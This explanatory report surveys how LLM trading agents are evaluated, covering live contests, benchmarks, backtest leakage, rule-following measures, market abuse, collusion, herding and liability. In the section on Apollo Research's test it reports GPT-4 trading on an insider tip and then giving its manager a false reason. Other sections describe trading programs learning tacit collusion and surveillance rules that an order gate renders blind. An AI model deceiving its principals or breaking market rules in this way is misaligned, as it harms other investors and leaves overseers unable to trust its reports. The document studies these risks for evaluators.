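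An agent with no skill has about a 50% chance of being ahead at any point, so a 17-day contest barely separates it from an excellent one. An agent with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 takes 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. By then the developer would have replaced the model many times, so the record would no longer describe a single agent.

### Identical agents with different results

In their second system, DXAP, Barton and colleagues compared three pairs of identical agents running on schedules 15 minutes apart. In each pair, one agent made money and the other lost it, with results of +$21 and −$88, +$17 and −$38, and +$9 and −$75. In another comparison, identical prompt templates produced results about $3,500 apart, and the group now treats any smaller difference between two designs as noise.

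Agents' rankings in one period also barely predicted their rankings in the next. The correlation was only 0.018, so an owner who chose the previous winner would have done about as well by choosing at random.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* found similar variation in its benchmark, rta-bench-1. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed (the number that controls a run's random parts) ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst of six models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so a single run of each could easily rank them wrongly.

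### Weaknesses of backtests

A backtest can provide a longer record by covering years of trading in a few hours, but a language model may have read about the period it is trading. In a test by rta-bench-1's developer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had to say how individual stocks had moved during 20-day windows of 2022, without being given any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation between its ranking of the moves and the actual ranking was 0.69, but fell to 0.25 for moves after its training data ended.

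Hiding company names and dates reduces this problem. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this in KTD-Fin, a benchmark on Chinese stocks. The benchmark supplied only prices and trading volumes, but when one model could see a stock's real code, it called the stock a defensive blue chip and recommended buying more. When the researchers replaced the codes with aliases and kept the numbers the same, the model declined to trade in all 25 trials.

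An agent that remembers a period does not necessarily earn higher returns in it. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better when it could see the real names, and agents that saw them mostly just held more stock. But a developer can't assume that memory didn't raise an agent's returns without testing for it.

Backtest software can also reveal future information. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so a decision at the 4 p.m. close may use a headline published that evening. On 2026 data, a rule that bought after good company results or forecasts and sold short after bad ones appeared to earn 32 basis points per trade. The same rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade when the software released each headline at its actual publication time and the rule traded at the next open.

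A developer who tries enough strategies will also find one that did well by chance. If a worthless strategy has a 5% chance of passing a test, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent worthless strategies will pass (1 − 0.95²⁰). Checking one result repeatedly has a similar effect. Barton and colleagues tracked the p-value of one finding, which is the probability of a result at least that strong if there is no real effect. It went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant, so the finding would have qualified if they had stopped at the first or last reading.

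Leaving out trading costs is an easier mistake to avoid, yet Xia and colleagues found that only 47 of 80 tested systems reported them explicitly. In rta-bench-1, GPT-5.6 Luna rated the tone of each stock's headlines, and the ratings slightly predicted the next day's returns. But a trader using them would have needed to replace 82% of the top-ranked stocks every day, and a cost of 2.7 basis points per purchase or sale would have erased the gain.

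Only 48 of the 80 systems controlled for survivorship bias, which arises when a backtest covers only companies that went on to do well. The effect can be large. An equal investment in each of the 56 large US companies on the benchmark's list would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, because the developer chose companies that are large today.

### Alpha Arena and other live contests

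Live contests keep future data from leaking into the test, but few last long enough to measure skill. In the first season of Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, six models each traded $10,000 of real money on Hyperliquid for about 17 days. When the season ended on November 3, 2025, Qwen3 Max had $12,231 and DeepSeek had $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $5,799, Gemini 2.5 Pro $5,445, Grok $4,208 and GPT-5 $4,126. Together, the six models lost about 30% of their starting money.

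A trading contest always has a winner, even if none of the entrants has any skill. If each of six models had an independent 50% chance of making money, at least one would do so 98% of the time (1 − 0.5⁶). At least one model made money in each of the 11 contests that the blog Flat Circle tracked, but the median model did so in only two, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*.

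Season 1.5 of Alpha Arena began on November 19, 2025, according to a Struct listing for bets on the winner. Eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks in four contests, each with different instructions and $10,000 per model. One contest required defensive trading, for example, and another used high leverage. The models lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12% and made money in all four contests. The other seven models therefore had only two profitable results out of 28.

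Four profits are stronger evidence than one, but these were not independent. The contests covered the same two weeks and the same kind of stocks, so one well-timed view of the market could have made money in all of them.

The rankings also changed greatly between seasons. Grok went from fifth to first and OpenAI's entry from last to second, while Qwen, which won the first season, dropped out of the top three. The developers had released newer models and the market was different, but models and markets will also have changed by the time an investor acts on the latest ranking. Season 1.5 appears to be the most recent, since Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), published in late November, still refers to two seasons.

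Agent Market Arena, a live benchmark, gives its agents the same verified news and prices for US stocks and cryptocurrencies, so none benefits from better data. Hua and colleagues cite it for the finding that an agent's design explained more of the variation in performance than its model did. Comparing designs and models separately is more informative than ranking finished products. But each trading day happens only once, so nobody can rerun the trial to see whether the same design would win again.

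### Separating skill from a rising market

An agent can beat its rivals simply by holding more stock while prices rise. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Business Standard that in the latest season Claude mostly bet on rising prices, while Gemini was also willing to bet on falling ones. Which approach earns more depends largely on how the market moves during the two-week season.

KTD-Fin therefore divides each agent's return into three parts. Market movement is what stocks in general earned, style is what the agent earned from habits such as favouring stocks that had recently risen, and selection is the remainder. Ten models chose among 300 large Chinese stocks, with names and dates hidden, over 548 trading days from January 2024 to April 2026. The table gives each part in percentage points, averaged over repeated runs, for four of the models.

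| Model | Total | Selection | Market | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8 | +0.2 | +35.0 | +16.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3 | −0.7 | +41.8 | +29.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9 | −14.9 | +40.0 | +11.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | +32.1 | +22.0 |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model with a positive selection result, and it was barely above zero. Five of the ten models had a median return across their runs above the index's 36.9%. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest median, 85.3%, but even this could easily be luck. Its annual ratio of excess return to volatility was 0.48, which gives a t-statistic of only 0.7 over about 2.3 years (0.48 × √2.3). At that rate, it would take about 17 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. The largest selection losses are harder to attribute to luck, and the four models with the worst selection results also traded the most.

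rta-bench-1 is a stronger test because it covers three different US markets: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising one of 2026. It charges trading costs and releases news at the right time. Its measure of skill is alpha, the return left after subtracting what an agent's exposure to the market and to common investing styles would have earned. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to +0.1%.

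Each run lasted about a year, and the alpha estimated from a single run had a typical standard error of 7.2 percentage points. An agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to be distinguishable from chance, so the average over all the runs is more informative than any single run. A simple trend-following rule returned 19.0% in 2026, while no model averaged more than 8.1%.

Replacing each stock an agent traded with a random one from the same sector gave much the same results. Removing the headlines did not measurably worsen results for two of the models either, although active agents tended to buy the stocks with the best news.

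The six models were small or mid-sized and made decisions only once a week, so the largest models, or more frequent trading, might do better. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on a related task. Each model wrote a program for choosing Chinese stocks, using data and feedback from 2022 and 2023, and the researchers then ran the programs on data from 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no program beat an equal investment in every stock, even though the models may have read about 2024 during training, which would have given them an unfair advantage.

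A ranking by profit can therefore show which agent finished ahead with a particular prompt on particular days. It can also draw attention to extreme behaviour. In one of the season 1.5 contests, Grok placed 158 trades and Qwen placed 1,418 under the same instructions, a difference that depends much less on luck than their profits do. To support a claim that one agent trades better than another, the organisers would have to run each agent many times in different markets, publish how much the results varied between identical runs and compare the agents with a simple alternative such as an index fund.

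### The agents compared with retail traders

Barton and colleagues compared DXAP's agents with a sample of retail traders on Hyperliquid. The figures cover the four days ending August 15, 2026, except the share of accounts that were ahead, which covers a week.

| | DXAP agents | Retail sample |
|---|---|---|
| Winning trades | 41% of 353 | 50% of 16,009 |
| Accounts ahead | 15% of 117 | 53% of 4,828 |
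| Bets on rising prices | About 78% | About 60% |
| Median position as a share of the account | 9.6% | 2.2% |
| Median time held | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |

The agents did worse on both measures of success, but four days is a very short record. If their trades were independent, the 9-point gap in the share of winning trades would be about 3.4 times its standard error. But positions opened on the same day are exposed to the same market moves, so they aren't independent. If the standard error is made 2.5 times as large, as for the bracket results, the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

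That correction alone can't explain the gap in how many accounts were ahead. But the agents bet on rising prices more often and took larger positions, so a week of falling prices would have hurt them more. Nearly all the active agents also used the same family of models, which could have led many of them into similar trades. The retail traders came from a leaderboard, which may leave out people who had lost their money and quit. The paper gives the size of this sample as 1,961 traders but bases the weekly figure on 4,828 accounts, so the two comparisons may not cover the same people.

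Most of the agents traded simulated money, while the retail traders used their own. The simulator left out slippage and liquidated positions late, which probably made the agents' results look better than they would have in real trading, so the true gap between the two groups could be wider.

An agent can make money even if most of its trades lose. One that gains 4% on each winning trade and loses 2% on each losing trade makes money when 41% of its trades win. The group's total loss is therefore better evidence than the share of winning trades that its agents traded badly. They lost $217,000 between June 8 and July 26 at a standard fee, and would have lost $148,000 with no fees.

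### Three models and 416 trading situations

The group also tested whether a different model would help. It gave three leading models the same 416 situations, which its agents had faced over seven days, and calculated regret, the gap between the result of a model's choice and the best result available. Average regret ranged only from 263.27 to 264.37 basis points, and no difference was statistically significant.

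The models did differ in how consistently they chose trades. In a separate test of 280 cases, the researchers removed the option of holding no position and ran each case three times. Claude Fable 5 changed the contract or the direction of its bet between runs in 35% of cases, while two Qwen3.7 models did so in roughly 90% to 95%. Some variation is reasonable, because more than one trade can fit a loosely worded strategy.

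These changes had no measurable effect on results, but that is weak evidence of reliability. The models' choices were about as good as random ones, and replacing one random choice with another doesn't change the average result. An owner may still care about the changes, because two accounts with the same instructions could end up holding different positions with different risks.

The replay comes from an internal report that nobody has peer reviewed, and it doesn't show that all models trade equally well. Short-term prices may have contained no pattern for a better model to find. The replay gives an operator a reason to consider cost, since the 416 decisions cost $8.25 with qwen3.7-plus and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5.

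### What to measure instead

Two agents can earn nearly the same return while differing greatly in how well they follow rules. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models trade stocks and cryptocurrencies with simulated money for 30 days. In the version with explicit trading rules, GPT-5.4 gained 5.74% and DeepSeek-V3.2 5.77%. Code scored the models' decisions from 0 to 1 on how well they satisfied the rules, and GPT-5.4 got 0.63 while DeepSeek-V3.2 got 0.85.

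Scores like these were also more stable than returns. Across the study's four specialised set-ups, pairs of models swapped places between 19 and 29 times in the return rankings, but at most eight times in rankings of how well they used tools, used memory, followed rules or worked together. A stable score can still be wrong, and another language model judged some of these abilities. Rule-following scores are easier to trust because code can check whether a model followed the rules.

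The next table proposes five measures for an operator or an independent tester to report.

| Measure | How to test it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of the mandate | Count departures per 1,000 decisions and the number of agents responsible | A harmful instruction that the agent follows |
| Rejected orders | Count the orders the gate blocks, by reason | Bad orders that stay within the limits |
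| Worst loss | Replay crashes and overnight price gaps, and record the largest drawdown | A kind of crash that nobody included |
| Repeatability | Give the agent the same recorded situation many times | A mistake it makes every time |
| Recovery from faults | Withhold replies, send old prices and restart the agent, then compare its records with the broker's | A fault that nobody thought to simulate |

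Breaches are much quicker to measure than skill because an agent makes so many decisions. The longest-running agents in DX Terminal Pro each made more than 6,000 in 21 days. Over that period, the returns of even an agent with S = 1 would have an expected t of only 0.24. But if a tester checked 6,000 independent decisions and found no breaches, she could be 95% confident that the true breach rate was below about 0.05% (3 ÷ 6,000). Errors tend to cluster, so the real limit would be less precise, but an owner would still learn far more from it than from three weeks of returns.

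Experiments on rules can also give clear answers with few runs. In six pairs of runs, telling a GPT-5.6 Luna agent to hold at least 30% cash in uncertain or worsening markets cut the share of its account in stocks by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and the share fell in every pair. Its maximum drawdown fell by 9.4 points. By contrast, the 91 runs in rta-bench-1 could not establish that any model was good at choosing stocks.

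If an agent has no rejected orders, it may have stayed within its limits, or the gate that checks its orders may not be working. An agent can also avoid every breach by never trading, so a tester should report how often it made the trades its mandate required.

The worst loss in a live account depends on luck as much as its profit does, because an agent trading in a calm month never faces a crash. Testing every agent on a replay of the same crash is fairer and can reveal behaviour that a year's return doesn't show. In the 2020 replay, the rta-bench-1 agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak and 14% at its lowest point. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they still had only 42% in stocks.

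An agent that passes all five tests can still be a bad investment. In DX Terminal Pro, 99.9% of valid transactions settled, but the median vault ended with about half of its money. An owner therefore needs to consider both the agent's reliability and its likely return after costs.

### Whether the results apply to other agents

Trading is an attractive setting for studying agents in general because results arrive within minutes or days, mistakes cost money, and brokers and blockchains keep records that the agent can't rewrite. When an agent drafts a contract or plans a project, nobody may notice a mistake for months. Zhao and colleagues use live markets to observe how agents gather evidence, use their memory and follow rules as prices and news constantly change.

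Profit is an unusually noisy measure of success, whereas a programming agent that runs its code through the same tests twice will usually get the same result. Traders also compete for the same gains, so the price may move before an agent can act on good news. In rta-bench-1, no measurable profit remained an hour after a headline appeared. A software bug, by contrast, does not become harder to fix because other people know the solution. A failure to beat the market and a profitable month are therefore equally weak evidence of how well an agent would do at programming or bookkeeping.

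A trading agent's actions are also unusually easy to check. Each order specifies an instrument, a direction and a quantity, so an order gate can check it against fixed limits. Similar limits would work for payments and refunds. But code can't easily tell whether an email misleads a customer or a legal summary leaves out an important exception. If trading agents prove safe because of their order gates, agents that write emails or legal summaries may not be as safe.

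Failures in the surrounding software are more likely to carry over to other kinds of work. Fixed identifiers, for example, prevented duplicate customer charges and emails in Li's tests. The order and length of a short list may also affect which suppliers or job candidates an agent chooses from it, as they affected the choices of DXAP's agents. The size of this effect could be quite different in each kind of work, so developers would have to measure it separately.

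## Market abuse and agents that move together

An agent can follow its mandate, stay within every limit on its account and still harm other people in the market. It may break a rule of market conduct while pursuing a lawful goal. It may also make the same trade as thousands of other agents at the same moment, so that orders that would be harmless alone move the price sharply.

An order gate that checks only size, price and position can let through all four kinds of conduct in this table.

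| Conduct | What it means | Why limits on one account can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-matching | An account is both the buyer and the seller in the same trade. | Both orders can be small and fairly priced, and the holding does not change |
| Spoofing | A trader places orders she intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. | Canceled orders never become positions |
| Insider dealing | Someone trades on important information that the public does not have, in breach of a duty. | The stock may be permitted and the order an ordinary size |
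| Tacit collusion | Competing traders hold back and earn more than they would by competing, without agreeing to do so. | Each account places smaller orders than it otherwise would |

Brokers and exchanges therefore also use surveillance rules, which check orders after they are sent and raise alerts without blocking anything. A rule for spoofing might flag large orders that an account canceled soon after trading in the opposite direction. The alert is only a reason to investigate, because the trader may have canceled because the price moved, and the orders alone cannot establish intent.

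### Accidental self-matches in TradeGauntlet

A self-match can happen by accident. Suppose an agent acts as a market maker, keeping a buy order slightly below the current price and a sell order slightly above it to earn the gap. It offers to sell XYZ at $10.02. The price rises, and the agent bids $10.03 without canceling the old offer, so its new order buys from its old one. The account gains nothing, but other traders see a sale and may think the stock is in demand. Doing this on purpose, known as wash trading, is illegal in US markets.

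*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested how often language models do such things during ordinary work. It ran 1,680 simulated sessions, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session covered 12 minutes of trading, with one decision per minute. In half of the sessions the model had to buy 40 lots (units of trading) cheaply, and in the other half it had to make a market. Some prompts included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Some sessions also had an order gate, which limited the size of orders and the number of prices the agent could quote, and rejected any order that would trade against the account's own orders. The strictest version also capped the account's total open orders.

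Neither model triggered an alert while buying. In market making, every alert was for a self-match. The table compares sessions without a gate to sessions with the strictest gate. "Fills" is the average number of lots that the model both bought and sold.

| Model and prompt | Sessions with alerts, no gate | Sessions with alerts, gate | Fills, no gate | Fills, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
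| Sonnet 5.5, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Haiku 5.5, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku 5.5, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

Sonnet may have matched its own orders more often because it traded more and quoted several prices at once. Across both prompts, the gate reduced its two-sided fills by 3.2 lots per session, or about 15%. Preventing self-matches probably accounts for only a small part of that reduction, because of the 89 Sonnet orders the gate rejected, 63 broke the limit on the number of prices and only 16 would have matched the account's own orders. A gate with only the self-match check might have prevented the same alerts while reducing fills much less.

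The reminder reduced Sonnet's alerts with no detectable loss of fills. Haiku rarely matched its own orders even without the reminder, and with it Haiku filled 2.8 fewer lots per session with no measurable benefit. Adding the reminder to every agent's prompt as a precaution would therefore have made Haiku perform worse.

The study covers two models from one company, one wording of each prompt and one simulated stock. Between 7% and 8% of the sessions were incomplete because the software couldn't read one of the model's replies. Nandi and colleagues wrote the surveillance rules themselves, and an alert under those rules does not mean that anyone broke the law.

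### Why zero alerts behind a gate prove little

The design of the test guaranteed the zeros in the table, so they don't show that the gate made Sonnet better behaved. The gate rejects any order that would trade against the account's own orders, and the surveillance rule raises an alert only when such a trade takes place. Even an agent that tried to trade with itself every minute would have produced no alerts.

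The same thing can happen with limits on quantity. If a gate caps an account's open orders at 20 lots and a surveillance rule raises an alert at 30, orders that pass the gate can never trigger the alert. A year without alerts would then show only that the broker's gate was switched on, not how the agents behaved or whether the rule could recognise real abuse.

Sonnet still tried to place 16 orders that would have matched its own, and the check rejected them. If its owner moved it to a broker without that check, the self-matches would probably return. Rule-based surveillance can miss patterns that nobody wrote a rule for, even when no gate blocks the orders, and broader detectors tend to flag legitimate traders more often.

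A gate on one account also can't check orders against the owner's other accounts. If an investor runs an agent at each of two brokers, and one agent sells XYZ while the other buys it, they may trade with each other without either gate rejecting an order.

### Apollo Research's insider-trading test

In 2023, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, produced the best-known example of an agent breaking a conduct rule in pursuit of a lawful goal. It had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio for an invented firm that badly needed better results. A colleague gave GPT-4 a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management did not approve of insider trading, and nobody had instructed it to use the tip or hide it. It often bought the shares anyway and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

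Apollo designed the situation to pressure the model, so the result shows that such behaviour was possible, but not how common it would be in ordinary use. A manager who read only GPT-4's report would have seen a sensible trade in a permitted stock.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the closest tests of later models concern other kinds of misconduct. Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet 5.5 to design a spoofing strategy that would avoid surveillance, and it refused in all 240 rounds. That is reassuring about explicit requests for misconduct, but GPT-4 had a legitimate task and came across an illegal way to do it better, which may be harder for a model to recognise as misconduct.

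*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) is closer to that situation. It gave a language model the role of a trader, sent it a long series of requests based on a real collusion case, and examined how the framing of the requests affected its behaviour. The study used one main model and one market, with few repetitions, so it can't establish a general rate of misconduct. It also warns that a misleadingly framed message could distort the advice a model passes to other trading software, even if the model places no orders itself.

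Famous tests also become less useful as newer models are trained on material about them. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), most of the leading or near-leading models showed some knowledge of a classic experiment on market bubbles when asked about it, but none could give the details. A model trained on accounts of Apollo's test might likewise refuse the tip because it recognised the scenario. The agent in *A Push Down the Mountain* gave no sign of recognising its case, never mentioning the lawsuit or settlement in more than 120,000 replies. Neither that study nor Sonnet's refusals show whether current models would still act on a tip.

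### How learning traders can collude without communicating

Unlike insider dealing, collusion requires more than one agent. To see why traders might gain from it, suppose two of them know that a share of XYZ is worth $13 while it trades at $10. Every 100 shares they buy in total raises the price by $1, and all their orders fill at the final price.

| A buys | B buys | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
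|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | $12.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| 75 | 75 | $11.50 | $112.50 | $112.50 |
| 110 | 75 | $11.85 | $126.50 | $86.25 |

If each buys 100 shares, neither can do better by changing only her own order. Both earn more if both hold back, but each is then tempted to buy more than her share, as A does in the last row. Human traders usually need an illegal agreement to prevent this. When both hold back, other investors lose because they sell at $11.50 instead of $12. The market price also becomes less informative about what the stock is worth.

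Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs could learn to hold back their trading without any agreement. They simulated a market in which several programs were given an asset's true value. Other traders bought and sold at random, a further group of investors ignored information about the value, and a market maker set the price. The programs could not communicate. They used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for each possible action and gradually favours the actions with the highest scores. Their only information about the past was the previous round's value and price.

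The programs still earned more than competition would have allowed, in two ways. When there was little random trading and prices did not closely follow the asset's value, they learned to punish one another. If one program bought too much, the price moved unusually far and the others responded by trading aggressively. This reduced everyone's profit, so holding back became the better choice. The punishment works only if the programs can detect the excess buying from the price.

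In a market with heavy random trading, a program can't tell whether a rival or a random trader moved the price, so the threat no longer works. The programs still held back in such a market because of a flaw in how they learned. A large order can lose a lot when random trades go against it. After a few such losses, the program gave large orders a low score and stopped placing them, so it never corrected the score, even though large orders would have been profitable on average. When a score was too high, the program kept using that action and eventually corrected the score. All the programs therefore moved towards small orders. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

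### Doubts about collusion in real markets

Dou and colleagues describe their experiment as a qualitative proof of concept, and it should not be read as a forecast. They were still revising the paper for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025. The main reason to doubt that the results apply to trading agents is that the programs in the experiment learned from the results of their own trades, which a deployed language model ordinarily does not do. An agent might keep notes on how rivals respond, but it wouldn't automatically adjust its behaviour after each loss as Q-learning does.

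All the programs also used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say that this helps collusion but isn't strictly necessary, and that real firms may become similar by building on the same underlying models. They concede that better algorithms could disrupt collusion caused by the learning flaw, but they think traders would avoid them because rivals would copy them until nobody made much profit. This is the weakest part of their argument, because the first trader to switch could earn extra profit until the others caught up, as A does in the example.

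Their own model implies that collusion becomes harder to sustain through punishment as more informed traders compete. A large US stock has many such traders, while a small crypto token may have only a few. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, adds that some earlier Q-learning results did not hold up with added noise, and that better learners may find it harder to collude. But research on pricing software reviewed in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* shows that newer methods can reach collusive prices with much less training than Q-learning, so long training is less of an obstacle than it once seemed.

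Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper says from the start that there was none. The distinction matters for deciding whether anyone has done something wrong, but investors on the other side of the trades get the same worse price whether the programs agreed to hold back or learned to.

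### Herding in DX Terminal Pro

Agents can affect prices together without having any information about one another. In DX Terminal Pro, the memecoin trial with real money, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents (45%) bought a token called FEET within one hour on March 1, 2026. Barton and colleagues counted 441 purchases in the peak minute. The software called the model for each agent about every five minutes, so roughly 700 agents made a decision each minute, and probably more than half of those deciding in the peak minute bought FEET.

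The agents could not communicate, but they all read the same market data. Each purchase of FEET raised the price and trading volume that later agents saw, which made the token look more attractive. Selling spread in a similar way. In the largest wave, agents made 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, typically 9.5 seconds apart.

Over the three weeks, Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 selling cascades, which they defined as at least ten agents selling the same token within ten minutes. Many of these could have happened by chance. About 300,000 blockchain actions over 21 days is roughly 100 every ten minutes, or about eight for each of the 12 tokens. If half were sales, an average token had four sales in any ten minutes. Ten sales would then be common in busy periods, even if every agent acted independently. To show how many cascades came from agents reacting to one another, the researchers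 would need to compare their count with the number expected by chance.

They also report, more reassuringly, that for 92.9% of trades, agents both bought and sold the same token within the same five-minute period. This shows that the agents rarely all traded in the same direction, but not that buying and selling were close to balanced. A period with 400 purchases and one sale would count. If only 5% of trades in a token were sales, and each trade were independent, a period with 100 trades would still include at least one sale 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The difference between purchases and sales in each period would be a better measure.

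The agents' holdings also became more alike. For each pair of agents, the researchers divided the number of tokens both held by the number that at least one of them held. The average rose from 0.304 to 0.473 during the trial. The tournament's eliminations may have caused part of this rise by leaving the agents with fewer tokens to choose from.

Barton and colleagues do not attribute the herding to a single cause. The shared model and prompt probably contributed, but people also rush into popular memecoins, and the trial had no comparable group of human traders. The market was also unusual because only agents could trade. In a stock market, other investors might have sold to the agents as the price rose or bought from them as it fell.

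### Whether different mandates keep agents apart

Agents may not all move together, because their owners want different things. Barton and colleagues attribute the trading in both directions to differences in settings, written strategies and existing holdings, since every agent used the same model. A cautious agent that already owned FEET had a reason to sell it to an eager one that did not. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) supports this with a simulated stock market in which language models consistently followed the different strategies they were given.

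Language models may also be less prone than people to some manias. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that models in experimental markets paid more attention to an asset's underlying value than people did, and did not produce the large bubbles that human traders do. FEET shows that this result may not hold in a market for tokens with no underlying business, where an agent has little information except what others are buying.

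Different mandates do not remove errors that the agents share. Suppose each agent's estimate of a stock's value is typically wrong by $1. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the average of N estimates is:

$1 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

With independent errors, the average of 100 estimates is typically wrong by 10 cents, and the average of 10,000 by only 1 cent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, both averages are typically wrong by about 55 cents. Adding agents hardly helps because the shared part of the error doesn't cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly argues that markets can produce sensible prices from many careless traders, but only if the traders make different mistakes.

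*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* found that adding more agents to a simulated market reduced risk when the models' shared reasoning was accurate, but this similarity became a danger when they all received the same misinformation. The invented SEC investigation described earlier is an example of such misinformation, and all three models in that test usually sold when they read it.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different behaviour either. In another test, DX Research Group reconstructed trading situations and swapped the tokens' names while keeping the market data. Across 18,560 calls with 383 names, models chose tokens named after animals more often than others. Barton and colleagues report similar patterns in Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen, although the models' explanations cited market data. An owner who switched to another of these models to avoid following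 the crowd might still end up holding the same token.

### The Bank of England's warning about stressed markets

In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify price swings when markets are already under stress (Breeden, 2026). She added that the danger would be greater if agents drifted from their original goals. She was describing a possible future, since trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but she thought this could change quickly.

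Different mandates also offer the least protection when markets are under stress. Suppose 1,000 agents own the same stock for different reasons. Some like its dividend, others its recent rise, and each has a stop order 5% below the current price. On an ordinary day, they trade at different times. If bad news takes the price down 5%, all 1,000 stop orders become market orders at once, whatever the agents' strategies. Each stop order is a sensible way to protect one account, but together the sales push the price lower, and brokers may then liquidate accounts that bought with borrowed money. Human investors' stop orders can do this too, so the added risk from agents depends on how many choose the same stocks and exit levels.

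DX Terminal Pro provides little evidence either way. It shows that agents with different mandates can rush into the same token, but it covers only three weeks in a small market with no link to the wider financial system. The 92.9% figure is an average over that period, which can hide a few minutes when nearly all agents are selling.

Breeden suggested exploring controls that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. An owner's kill switch can't do this because it affects only that owner's account. If every owner's switch also sold their holdings, using them all at once would add to the fall.

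The Bank has begun to test these risks. It told Parliament's Treasury Committee that its work would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off, and rejected the committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). It is also working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, on a simulated market where language models manage portfolios. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which listed the work as ongoing in June, says the researchers plan to compare the models with simple rule-based traders and identify what makes agents act alike. That comparison could show whether language models make a sell-off worse than older trading software would, which neither DX Terminal Pro nor the collusion experiments can establish.

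## Who answers for an agent's trade

When an agent's mistaken order loses a customer money, responsibility involves three separate questions: who bears the loss, who had a duty to prevent it, and who can show what happened. For example, the customer may bear the loss from a mistake the broker should have caught, while only the AI company has the records to prove it.

Suppose an investor has turned off trade approval and tells her agent to buy $1,500 of XYZ Inc. The agent looks up the name and buys $1,500 of XYZ Energy, an unrelated company. Her order gate accepts the order because XYZ Energy is also on her list of permitted stocks, the price is fair and the amount is below her $2,000 limit. By the time she notices, XYZ Energy has fallen 20%, and she sells the shares for $1,200, a loss of $300. XYZ Inc. has risen 5% in the meantime, so she is $375 worse off than if the agent had done what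 she asked.

### What customers agree to

The customer initially bears the loss, because the trade is binding and the money came from her account. She can recover it only if someone else agreed to cover it or broke a duty to her. Finder compared the disclosures of five platforms and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The table summarises that comparison, and Robinhood's own pages confirm the Robinhood row.

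| Product | Risk and monitoring | Limits and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, agentic account | The customer assumes all risk, and Robinhood does not supervise, monitor or audit the agent | Separate account, a notification for each trade, and the option to disconnect the agent at any time |
| Public, Agents | The customer alone decides whether a strategy suits her and checks the instructions | She approves each agent before it starts |
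| SoFi, Composer | The customer makes the final decision on every trade, and Composer does not monitor individual investments unless it says so in writing | She sets the trading rules in advance and can backtest them |
| Coinbase for Agents | The customer takes full responsibility for her trading | Separate sub-account, permitted assets, and caps on capital and trade size |
| Webull, MCP server | The customer checks orders and monitors positions, and Webull accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions | Connects to her main account, with no separate account described |

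Robinhood warns on its help page that AI agents can misinterpret instructions and says it is not responsible for losses from their decisions.

The platforms differ more in the limits they offer. Robinhood's separate account would keep the agent away from the rest of her money, while an agent connected to Webull trades in her main account. Coinbase's asset permissions could stop an agent from buying the wrong token, unless that token was also permitted. With Composer, the mistake would probably happen earlier, when the AI turned her request into trading rules, so she could notice the wrong company before she switched on the strategy.

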